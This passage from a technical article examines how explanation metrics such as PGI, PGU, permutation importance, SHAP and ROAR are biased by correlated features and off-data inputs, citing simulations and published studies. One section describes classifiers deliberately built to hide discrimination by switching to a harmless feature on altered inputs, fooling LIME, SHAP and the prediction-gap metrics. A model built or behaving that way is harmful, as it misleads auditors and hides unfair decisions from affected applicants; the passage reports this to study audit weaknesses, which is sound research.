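|---|---|---|
| a, c, b | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| c, a, b | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The two models still make the same prediction for every real applicant, but PGI scores the income-first ranking higher for the first model and the savings-first ranking higher for the second. In the second model, income has a total weight of 1 and savings has a weight of 0.6, but savings ranks first because each of the two income columns has a weight of only 0.5.

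Extrapolation can also change the ranking, and someone who wants to hide what a model does can exploit this. Rawal and colleagues tested PGI and PGU on models built with a published attack on LIME and SHAP. These models use a protected feature, such as sex, when the input looks like real data, and a harmless feature when it looks artificially altered. An explanation that names the protected feature should score higher than one naming the harmless feature.

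For one of the credit models, PGI was 0.032 for the correct explanation and 0.148 for the false one. PGI failed to rate the correct explanation as better in 3 of 10 tests, and PGU failed in 7. These models were designed to deceive, so we can't infer much about ordinary models from the failure rates. But the tests show that a model's behaviour on altered inputs can determine which explanation scores better, even if that behaviour never affects a real applicant.

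### Why more noise samples don't help

More random draws bring the estimate closer to the exact gap. But the exact gap is still computed by changing some features while holding the rest fixed, so it includes the full effect of extrapolation and redundancy.

More draws can even make the result more misleading. The scores of 0.59 and 0.61 for the second model with savings are exact. An evaluator who used only a few draws might see no clear difference between the two rankings and leave the question open, but enough draws would make the evaluator certain that savings should come first.

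## How large is the bias when features are correlated?

Researchers have measured the bias most directly in *permutation importance*, a score that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 along with random forests. The evaluator shuffles one column of the data, runs the model on the altered rows and checks how much worse its predictions become:

importance of feature j = average error with column j shuffled − average error on the original data

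If a model has an average squared error of 4, and shuffling income raises this to 20, the importance of income is 16.

A prediction gap is calculated for a single input and doesn't require the correct answer, while permutation importance covers a whole dataset and compares predictions with actual outcomes. But Borgonovo and colleagues prove that with squared error and a model that predicts perfectly, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the prediction. This is the squared prediction gap for one feature, averaged over the dataset, with shuffled values instead of noise.

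### A simulation with known coefficients

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch, generated data from a formula with ten features:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise

Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, which have a correlation of either 0 or about 0.9. For the true formula, permutation importance has a known value, whatever that correlation is:

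| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x₁ to x₅ | 1.0 | 0.167 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |

Hooker and colleagues use these values as the target. They count a score as biased if the trained model gives a different result from the true formula under the same shuffling. Whether shuffling is a sensible way to define importance for correlated features is a separate question, which they say depends on the application.

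The experiment used random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions, each trained on 2,000 observations, and averaged the rankings over repeated simulations. With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, with x₁ to x₅ tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₉ too, although x₉'s coefficient is 20% larger. The linear regressions kept the correct order.

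The study reports ranks rather than scores, but the table gives a lower bound on the inflation. For x₁ to overtake x₉, its score has to rise by at least 44% relative to that of x₉, because 0.240 is 1.44 times 0.167.

In a further experiment, Hooker and colleagues varied the correlation, in seven steps from 0 to 0.9, and the number of observations, from 100 to 5,000. They lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅. In small samples, correlation was enough to rank them above those three features, which requires inflating their relative importance by at least 56%. When the correlation was weak, more data removed the error.

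When it was strong, more data only reduced it. Counting from the least important feature, x₁ and x₂ share places 3, 4 and 5 with x₈, so their average place should be 4. At high correlations it never fell below 5, even with 5,000 observations. (The paper gives the correct place as 4 in a figure caption and as 5 in the text, but the coefficients imply 4.)

This kind of error can mislead an analyst who chooses features by repeatedly dropping the one with the lowest importance score and retraining the model. Hooker and colleagues point out that the analyst could keep both x₁ and x₂, even though each adds little once the other is present, and discard features that predict more.

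### Why linear regression shows no inflation

For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and colleagues prove that the average permutation importance over all shuffles is:

importance of feature j = 2 × (fitted coefficient of j)² × variance of j

The correlation between features doesn't appear in this formula. The proof starts by splitting the error after shuffling into the original error plus the change in the prediction. Squaring this sum gives three terms:

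1. The square of the original error, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts the error on the original data.
2. Twice the product of the original error and the change in the prediction. This averages zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every feature.
3. The square of the change in the prediction. The change is the coefficient times the difference between the old and new values of feature j, so the other features drop out.

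The factor of 2 comes from the last term, because the old and new values each contribute one variance to the average squared difference. The formula for a linear model's PGI contains no correlation for the same reason.

The theorem takes the fitted coefficients as given, but correlation makes them harder to estimate. This hardly matters in the simulation, where the noise is so small that the regression estimates the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to within about 0.02. With only 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of 1, however, the average squared coefficient, and so the average importance, would be about 58% too high for x₁ and x₂, compared with 12% for an independent feature. Extrapolation does not bias a linear model's scores, but they can still be inflated when the data are scarce and noisy.

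A linear regression can have no bias or a very large one, depending on how importance is defined. If conditional replacement is the standard, the correct importance of x₁ and x₂ is 0.033, so the linear model's 0.167 is five times too high.

### Why forests and neural networks do

Extrapolation explains why a random forest can give a high score to an irrelevant feature that is correlated with a relevant one. In the simulation, though, x₁ and x₂ matter equally and both scores rise, so an explanation has to account for both increases.

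Hooker and colleagues attribute this to the way trees are split. A split on x₁ also separates most of the high values of x₂ from the low ones. In the data, the outcome rises by about 1.9 when x₁ rises by 1, because x₂ rises by about 0.9 at the same time. When x₁₀ rises by 1, the outcome rises by only 1.5. The most useful first split for a tree is therefore usually on x₁ or x₂, although x₁₀ has the largest coefficient. The correlated features get more splits, so the forest fits their effects more closely than those of features it rarely splits on.

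Breiman designed a version of permutation importance for random forests. It calculates each tree's error on the observations left out of that tree's training, then averages over the trees. In small samples, this version inflated the importance of correlated features the most.

A simplified case suggests one reason. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, both features are near 0, and shuffling raises x₁ to 1. The correct prediction for the altered input is 1. Half of the trees group it with training points where both features are high, and predict 2. The other half group it with points where both are low, and predict 0. The forest's average prediction is 1, which is correct, and its squared change from the original prediction of 0 is also 1. But if the evaluator squares each tree's change before averaging, the results are 4 and 0, which average 2, double the score from the forest's prediction.

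For neural networks, the problem is mostly erratic output away from the data, which raises the importance score whether the output is too high or too low. In the simulation, unsystematic errors with a typical size of 0.27 on the shuffled inputs would raise the importance of x₁ from 0.167 to 0.240, level with x₉. For comparison, the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1.

This also means that the bias should depend on how smoothly a particular network extends its predictions beyond the data. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with different software, correlation raised the scores of x₁ and x₂ for random forests but hardly changed them for neural networks. Their networks explained 99% of the variance in new data, about as much as the linear regressions did, while the forests explained 85%. A network that has learned an almost perfectly linear formula may continue it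 into regions without data. The two studies agree about forests, but we can't say in general that correlation inflates the scores of neural networks.

### Real data

With real data nobody knows the correct importance, so researchers compare the ordinary score with one that avoids unrealistic inputs. Hooker and colleagues did this with a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high on ordinary permutation importance but low when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Most other features ranked similarly on both measures. An analyst who kept only the features with the highest ordinary scores might have chosen temperature instead of the year, which could have made later predictions worse.

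The largest reported inflation comes from Borgonovo and colleagues' study of Boston house prices. In their regression with products of features, the share of land zoned for large plots appeared to be the most important feature, with a score of about 220 squared thousands of dollars. When they chose new values to fit the house's other features, the score dropped to 0.72, and access to highways and the property tax rate became the most important features.

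A rough calculation shows that 220 is too large to be a reasonable measure of what one feature contributes. The prices have a variance of about 84. If the evaluator gave every house the prediction for some other house at random, the average squared error would rise by roughly 160. Shuffling the zoning column alone raised the error by more than that. This suggests that the model was predicting prices far outside the normal range, and its predictions after shuffling did have a long tail of extreme values.

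The ratio of 220 to 0.72 is about 300, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the bias. Another method of choosing realistic values gave a score of 54 for the same model, which would make the ratio about 4. Both methods also remove any importance the feature shares with others, so part of the drop comes from defining importance differently rather than from correcting an error.

Other models for the same houses were less affected. For a neural network, the ordinary score for highway access was three to four times the restricted scores, but highway access and the tax rate were the top two features on every version of the score. The random forest's scores changed much less. In the simulation, by contrast, the forest's scores were inflated and the neural network's weren't, so the type of model alone doesn't determine the size of the bias.

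In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) used SHAP and permutation importance to explain models that detect attacks on computer networks. They report that strongly correlated features were one source of inconsistent explanations.

### Models built to hide discrimination

Rawal and colleagues measured PGI and PGU directly in their test on deceptive models. The test shows what can happen when a model behaves differently on inputs far from the data, but it did not vary the correlation between features.

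The models come from an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. They use a protected feature to make decisions about realistic inputs, and a harmless feature, which Rawal and colleagues call a foil, for inputs that look altered. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on altered inputs, so their explanations show the foil as important even though the models' decisions about real people are still discriminatory.

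Rawal and colleagues used three datasets: German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on crime in US communities. The credit models favoured men, and the criminal-justice models favoured white people. Each dataset had models designed to fool LIME and others designed to fool SHAP. Some models had two foils instead of one, which brought the total to ten cases.

They wrote the explanations by hand instead of running an explainer. Each explanation named one feature as the most important, which was the protected feature, a foil or one of the others. A metric passed a case if it scored the explanation that named the protected feature better than those that named a foil. The table gives the PGI at k = 1.

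| Dataset | Designed to fool | Protected feature | Foil or foils | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.018 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.037 | 0 | 0.037 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.006 | 0 | 0.067 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.006 | 0, 0.001 | 0.075 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.005 | 0.039, 0.041 | 0.010 |
| Crime | LIME | 0.103 | 0 | 0.029 |
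| Crime | SHAP | 0.089 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Crime | LIME | 0.101 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.034 |
| Crime | SHAP | 0.094 | 0.006, 0.005 | 0.008 |

PGI failed in three cases, with the false explanation scoring about five to eight times as high as the correct one. Three may be an undercount because it ignores the last column. In two of the COMPAS cases that PGI passed, explanations that named some other feature scored more than ten times as high as the correct explanation, and in one of the credit cases they tied with it. If the correct explanation had to beat all the alternatives, PGI would succeed in only four of the ten cases, all from the crime data.

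PGU failed in seven cases, mostly by small margins. In one COMPAS case, the correct explanation scored 0.481 and the false one 0.479, where lower is better. In two of the seven cases, the correct explanation beat or tied with one false explanation and lost to or tied with the other.

Small margins are expected at k = 1 because PGU then adds noise to every feature except one, so most of the noise is the same whichever feature the explanation names. In eight of the ten cases, PGU was between about 0.43 and 0.54 for every explanation. Because these models give yes-or-no answers, this means the noise reversed the decision about half the time, whichever feature the evaluator left unchanged. We would expect this if the noise made the model switch to its other rule and the two rules were largely unrelated.

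Rawal and colleagues conclude that models designed to fool LIME and SHAP also fool PGI and PGU because the metrics are so similar to the explainers. The results support this only weakly. PGI adds the same kind of noise as LIME, so it should fail most often on models designed to fool LIME. But it failed in one of the five cases with those models and in two of the five with models designed to fool SHAP.

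The study also tested its authors' own metric, AXE, which ranked the correct explanation first in all ten cases. AXE uses only the model's predictions for real data, where these models always follow the protected feature, so this attack could hardly have affected it. The study is therefore a weak test of AXE, though it is good evidence that a model's behaviour away from the data can mislead PGI and PGU.

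### Images and text

An experiment like the ten-feature simulation is harder to design for images and text, because researchers can't set the correlation between pixels in real photographs and have no formula for the correct importance of a word.

Researchers can change the method of removal and see whether the results change. In the false balloon example that Petsiuk and colleagues described, the background affected the score, and in *Making Sense of Dependence* the best-scoring explainer changed between the deletion and insertion tests. That change may partly reflect a real difference in what the two tests measure, so it doesn't show how large the error from unrealistic images is.

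With text, how far the altered input is from normal inputs depends on the metric, even for the same explanation. In the earlier restaurant review, PGI-text at k = 1 leaves a normal sentence, while PGU-text leaves only the word "not".

### How much of this applies to PGI?

None of these studies varied the correlation between features and measured the effect on PGI. The size of the bias in PGI must therefore be inferred from related measures, mainly permutation importance, and there are reasons to expect PGI's bias to be smaller than theirs.

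PGI usually changes the features by less than shuffling does. In the ten-feature simulation, every feature runs from 0 to 1, the scale that Agarwal and colleagues use in OpenXAI. Shuffling changes a feature by about 0.41 (root mean square), while OpenXAI's noise changes it by 0.1. When the correlation is 0.9, the average squared distance between x₁ and the value predicted from x₂ is nearly nine times as large after shuffling as in the original data, but only 1.6 times as large after adding noise.

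PGI also uses absolute changes, while the importance scores in the simulation use squared ones. For x₁ to overtake x₉, its squared effect has to rise by 44%, which is only a 20% rise in its absolute effect. The ranking reverses at the same point, but the reported inflation looks smaller.

Finally, PGI scores a whole ranking rather than a single feature, and averaging over k reduces the effect of misplacing a few features. Suppose extrapolation raised the effective coefficients of x₁ and x₂ from 1 to 1.25, just above the 1.2 of x₉. According to the formula for linear models, an explanation that wrongly ranked both above x₉ would then have a higher average PGI than the correct ranking, but only by 0.2%.

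A bias of that size could change which of two explainers ranks higher when their scores are close, but it couldn't produce the large differences in OpenXAI's results. For the HELOC neural network, the gradient's PGI was more than 80% higher than SHAP's. The bias could be larger in real data, where many features are correlated rather than just two.

These arguments apply only to the bias from extrapolation. The bias from redundancy doesn't shrink as the noise does, and in the earlier example with annual and monthly income it reversed the ranking of two explanations for an exactly linear model. The theorem about linear regression doesn't rule this out, because it takes as given how the model splits weight between the two income columns.

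Researchers could adapt the ten-feature simulation to measure the bias in PGI directly. They would train the same models at each level of correlation, then use several noise widths to calculate the PGI of the correct ranking and of one that moves x₁ and x₂ up. Comparing the results with those for the true formula would show how strong the correlation has to be before the wrong ranking gets a higher PGI than the correct one.

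## Is testing on impossible inputs a mistake or the right test of the model?

A high score that comes from impossible inputs is an error only if an explanation should describe how the model behaves on possible inputs. Some researchers think it should, while others want it to describe the model as a function, which returns an output for any combination of numbers, including combinations that no applicant has. They have argued mostly about SHAP rather than prediction gaps, but SHAP involves the same choice because it needs the expected prediction when only some of an applicant's features are available, and someone has to decide which values to fill in for the rest.

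### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Suppose a model takes two inputs, a and b, and returns a. Both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For one applicant, both inputs equal 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 1 between the two features.

Suppose SHAP adds b first. With marginal replacement, the value of b does not affect the values filled in for a, so the expected prediction stays at 0. With conditional replacement, a is likely to be high when b is high, so the expected prediction rises to 0.9. The table shows what each feature adds in each order.

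| Order | Marginal, a | Marginal, b | Conditional, a | Conditional, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, then a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Conditional replacement gives b almost as much credit as a, even though changing b never changes the output. The credit for b is always half the correlation, so two identical features would get equal shares.

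### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue that conditional replacement is wrong. They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number the bank enters into the model. The real income is connected to the applicant's job, savings and loan, but the entered number affects only the model's output, and editing it leaves the rest of the form unchanged.

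In causal inference, editing an input is an intervention, which differs from observing its value. Applicants with low incomes are more likely to ask for small loans, but typing in a low income doesn't change the loan that an applicant asked for. To measure what an input does, one should therefore set its value and let the other inputs vary as they normally do, regardless of that value. This method, called marginal replacement, requires no knowledge of what causes what in the real world, because the only causal claim is that the model's inputs determine its output.

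Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and approximated it with marginal replacement, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal replacement was the right method, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates were a mistake.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They tested both kinds of SHAP value on linear models and took each feature's coefficient times its distance from the average as the correct answer. For a linear model, that product is the marginal SHAP value, so marginal replacement could differ from the correct answer only through estimation error.

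Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue from a rule they call Dummy, which requires that a feature the model never refers to gets an attribution of zero. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional replacement still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. Someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude from such an explanation that the model uses a feature it ignores.

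Some of the credit in this experiment may have come from the basic estimation method, which looked for other patients with exactly the same values. When no other patient shares any of a patient's values, the method gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. But in the example with a and b, which assumes perfect knowledge of the data, b still gets 0.45.

The Dummy rule doesn't settle the dispute, though. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) points out that the original rule from game theory applies to the function that SHAP divides up, which is the expected prediction given the available features. Conditional SHAP values always obey that version. In the example, b is useful in this sense because it moves the expected prediction from 0 to 0.9. Insisting that b should get nothing assumes that the explanation is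 about the model's formula rather than how much each feature reveals about the output.

### The case against it

Rawal and colleagues take the opposite view in their principle of *on-manifold evaluation*. The data manifold is the region of feature combinations that occur in the data. They say that changing the model's predictions only outside this region should not change the score of an explanation for a real input. PGI and PGU violate the principle because they run the model on altered inputs that may lie outside the region.

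Others had made the same objection to SHAP. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland argued that in risk management, marginal replacement produces implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) also argued against explanations that rely on off-manifold inputs. Yeh, Lee and colleagues give an example with images in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022). If a classifier tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog, an explainer that blacks out pixels may explain a photograph of a real dog largely by the classifier's reaction to black pixels.

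This objection matters even to someone who wants to explain the function itself. In the example with a and b, marginal replacement gave a sensible answer because the model returns a everywhere. A neural network may have learned to return a only where it had data. Suppose two networks both return a whenever a and b differ by at most 1.5, as they do in more than 99.9% of real inputs. When the difference is larger, one network still returns a, while the other returns b.

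| Network's output when a and b are far apart | Marginal, a | Marginal, b | Conditional, a | Conditional, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The networks treat practically every real applicant identically, but marginal replacement ranks a first for one and b first for the other.

A defender of marginal replacement can correctly answer that both rankings are accurate, since the second network does respond to b in part of its input space. But chance during training largely determines which of the two networks the bank gets, so retraining could reverse the explanation without changing the decisions. An explanation like this describes the function accurately but gives an applicant very little information about the decision.

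A developer can also deliberately choose the model's off-manifold behaviour, as in the models built to hide discrimination. Conditional replacement protects better against this, but Yeh and colleagues found that it is vulnerable too, partly because some real people are unusual. If an applicant has an extremely rare income, every loan size produces a rare combination, so even the conditional average is computed over inputs where the developer can change the model almost unnoticed.

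The on-manifold principle also has a drawback. A metric that follows it must give an explanation the same score for any two models that agree on all real data, even if they use different features. That difference matters as soon as something goes wrong with the data.

### Choosing by purpose

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional replacement should depend on what the explanation is for. Marginal replacement is "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features that the model uses, while conditional replacement is "true to the data" because it also reflects how the features vary together.

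This advice favours marginal replacement for debugging. An engineer may need to know whether a health model uses weight or body-mass index (BMI), which are closely related. Marginal replacement can show which one the model uses, whereas conditional replacement would give credit to both.

Impossible inputs can also reach a model in practice. If the bank's data feed fails and every income arrives as zero, the model will receive applicants with no income and large mortgages. An engineer preparing for this needs to know the model's output on such inputs, so erratic output is a useful finding. The replacement values should resemble the errors the engineer expects, which may be zeros or misplaced decimal points instead of other people's incomes. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) accepts inputs such as teenage grandmothers when the aim is to reconstruct the model's decision boundary. It adds that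 regulators may want to know how a model in use performs on hypothetical cases outside the data.

Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with a refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking.

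Marginal SHAP is bound to win this removal test, because setting a feature to its average changes a linear score by exactly that feature's marginal SHAP value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they explain the result. The test also assumes that the applicant can change one feature and keep the rest fixed. That assumption fits editing a form better than getting a better-paid job, which would probably change the applicant's savings too.

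Advice about real changes requires knowing which features cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes this knowledge in the calculation, and the result may match either of the other methods. Suppose a is income, b is years of education, and they are correlated only because education raises income. Education then gets 0.45, as it does with conditional replacement, because more education would raise the prediction. If b is the size of the loan, and people borrow more because they earn more, b gets nothing, because asking for a larger loan doesn't raise income. However, people rarely know the causal structure of their data.

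### Auditing for discrimination

An auditor may want to know whether a model directly uses a protected feature, such as sex, or whether its decisions follow sex through other features. Marginal replacement suits the first question, and conditional replacement suits the second.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the indirect case with health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out BMI. BMI therefore had a marginal SHAP value of zero, but conditional replacement gave it substantial credit once they included it in the explanation. They see this as a way to check whether a model relies on a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately excluded. Sundararajan and Najmi count giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use as a fault, but it is useful here. Yeh and colleagues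 note that earlier work was split on this point.

Credit given to an excluded feature shows only that predictions vary with that feature. It doesn't show that the model discriminates unfairly, because a feature with a legitimate role may be correlated with a protected one. Chen and colleagues also concede that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can find proxies.

Conditional replacement can also make direct discrimination look smaller. Suppose the model in the earlier example uses only a, and a is the protected feature. Its credit falls from 1 to 0.55 because the bank also gives the model a correlated column that it doesn't use. With nine exact copies of a, the protected feature would get only a tenth of the credit. In the health data, the other features also lost importance when BMI was added to the feature list.

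An auditor should therefore look at both kinds of value. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes combining them in a way that separates the model's effects from those of dependence between features. In the original example, such a report could show that b gets nothing from the model's formula and 0.45 from its correlation with a, so the auditor wouldn't mistake a proxy for an input that the model uses. The risk of deliberate deception would remain, because the part that describes the formula still relies on the model's output for unrealistic inputs.

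### Learning about the world

A scientist may care about a model only for what it suggests about nature. Chen and colleagues studied this case using measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated a drug response by summing the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, and adding some noise. They then trained a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group.

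Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones. This makes sense because the Lasso may drop a gene that matters and keep a correlated neighbour. Marginal SHAP values give the dropped gene no credit, while conditional ones give it a share of its neighbour's. But conditional values also credit genes that are merely correlated with a relevant one, so the ranking is better suited to choosing which genes to test next than to showing which ones cause the response.

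Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by keeping marginal replacement and changing the model to an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Tuning and training it took seconds, while the calculations for conditional replacement took six hours. The experiment therefore supports sharing credit among correlated genes, but it doesn't show that this has to happen in the explainer. The simulated response was a simple sum, which suits linear models, so the result may not carry over to more complicated biology.

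### Matching the metric to the claim

The dispute differs for prediction gaps because the evaluator starts with the applicant's complete input instead of adding features one at a time. Suppose the model still returns a, and the applicant has a third feature, c, unrelated to the others. The table gives the gaps at k = 1 when the evaluator draws new values instead of adding noise. Higher PGI and lower PGU are better.

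| Feature ranked first | Marginal PGI | Marginal PGU | Conditional PGI | Conditional PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, which the model uses | 1.17 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| b, a proxy for a | 0 | 1.17 | 0 | 0.36 |
| c, unrelated to a | 0 | 1.17 | 0 | 1.17 |

PGI gives b no credit with either kind of replacement, because changing b alone never changes the output. The objection that conditional replacement rewards unused features therefore applies only to PGU, which keeps the top-ranked feature and replaces the others. If the evaluator keeps b and chooses a value of a that fits it, the prediction stays close to the original. Only conditional PGU gives different scores to the proxy and the unrelated feature.

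The way a metric removes features should match what the explanation claims about them. To test a claim that the model responds to the income entered on the form, the evaluator should change that number and leave the other features alone. To test a claim that income is enough to predict the decision, the evaluator should keep the income and fill in the other features with values plausible for someone with that income. With OpenXAI's noise, PGI and PGU can test the first claim, at least for small changes, but they can't detect when one feature is a proxy for another.

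An explainer and a metric can disagree even when they use the same kind of replacement. Suppose the model returns a + 0.4c, and features a, b and c all equal 1. Conditional SHAP gives a 0.55, b 0.45 and c 0.4, so it ranks the unused feature b above c. At k = 2, conditional PGU penalizes this ranking because it keeps a and b, and b adds nothing once a is known. Keeping a and c would preserve the prediction exactly. SHAP credits b for the information it provides when a is missing, which the evaluator can test only by keeping b without a.

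## Does retraining the model without the features remove the bias?

If a model gives unreliable output on unfamiliar inputs, the evaluator can train a new model on inputs of that kind. This removes much of the extrapolation error but not the effect of redundant features, and the evaluator is then testing a different model from the one the explanation describes.

The best-known test of this kind is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, designed for image classifiers. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation studies.) It works as follows:

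1. Train a classifier, and use an explainer to rank the pixels of every image in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
6. Compare the results with those for a random ranking.

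A large fall in accuracy counts in the explainer's favour. Training the same network twice gives slightly different results, so the study trained five classifiers for each setting and averaged their results. It also used an edge filter as a second control. Like the random ranking, the filter ignores the model, so any useful explainer should beat it.

### The results in 2018

The experiments used three collections of photographs: ImageNet (about 1.3 million training images of many kinds of objects), Food 101 (dishes), and Birdsnap (birds).

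On ImageNet, the original classifier was right 76.7% of the time. Replacing 90% of the pixels, chosen by the random ranking, cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on such pictures reached 63.5%. So only about 13 of the 76 points lost reflect missing information, and the rest came from showing the original classifier a kind of picture it had never seen.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the retrained classifiers on Food 101. Accuracy was 84.5% with no pixels removed. Guided Backprop is a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals passing back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of gradients taken at noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients.

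| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.7 | 75.8 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 81.2 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 83.8 | 83.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 84.0 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backprop | 80.1 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 84.0 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 79.3 | 64.8 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 79.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues concluded that the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. In their figures, however, Guided Backprop slightly beat the random ranking on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed. SmoothGrad did no better, although it takes 15 times as many gradient calculations. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin.

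The poor results came partly from ranking signed values, which puts strongly negative attributions last. Squaring the values before ranking made the three basic explainers slightly better than random.

### The new model can find the information elsewhere

The simplest retraining test for tabular data is to drop one column, train a new model and measure how much the error rises. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) importance. For a linear model, we can work out what LOCO measures.

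Suppose the outcome is a + b + 0.5c plus some noise. All three features have a variance of 1, a and b have a correlation of 0.9, and c is unrelated to both. When the evaluator drops a and retrains, the new model raises the coefficient of b from 1 to 1.9 to make up for it. All it loses is the part of a that b can't predict, which, as before, has a variance of 0.19. In general:

rise in squared error = coefficient² × share of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict

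The rise is 0.19 each for a and b, and 0.25 for c. LOCO therefore ranks c first, although its coefficient is half the size of the other two coefficients. Dropping a and b together raises the error by 3.8, ten times the sum of their separate scores.

These numbers match conditional replacement up to a factor of 2, the same factor as in permutation importance. Drawing a new value of a given b changes this model's prediction by 0.38 in squared terms, twice the LOCO score. Retraining therefore gives the conditional answer without modeling how the features depend on one another, but an evaluator who finds the conditional answer misleading will find LOCO misleading too.

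ROAR removes a growing set of pixels, so it should eventually remove all the copies of a piece of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues expected accuracy to fall suddenly when the last of a group of redundant features is removed. This works if the explanation ranks the whole group near the top, but if it ranks one member first and another last, accuracy may stay steady for most of the curve. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on small photographs did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, for Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and a version of SHAP. We can't determine from the curve alone whether these explainers chose unimportant pixels or the remaining pixels were good substitutes.

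The problem is worse for models that use some features and ignore others. Suppose a decision tree splits on annual income and never looks at monthly income. An explanation that names annual income is correct, but after the evaluator deletes that column, a new tree will split on monthly income and predict just as well. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues warn that a random ranking can score higher here than the best possible one. They suggest masking the ignored inputs before retraining, or recalculating the explanation after each round. Tree models are common for tabular data, where prediction gaps are popular, so this warning often applies.

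### Which model is the test about?

*GANMEX* (2020), a paper about explaining why a classifier chose one class over another, points out that ROAR measures a series of retrained models. ROAR's results therefore reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than they reflect the model being explained.

In the earlier example of two banks, one model uses annual income and the other averages annual and monthly income. If the evaluator deletes annual income and retrains, both banks get a new model that uses monthly income and loses no accuracy. The test gives the same result for both banks, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when the annual figure is wrong needs a different answer for each.

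Hooker, Erhan and colleagues accept that the models differ but argue that the test is still meaningful, because if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. That seems reasonable for a network of the same design trained on the same task. The reverse inference is weaker, because accuracy can stay high even when the original model relied heavily on the removed inputs.

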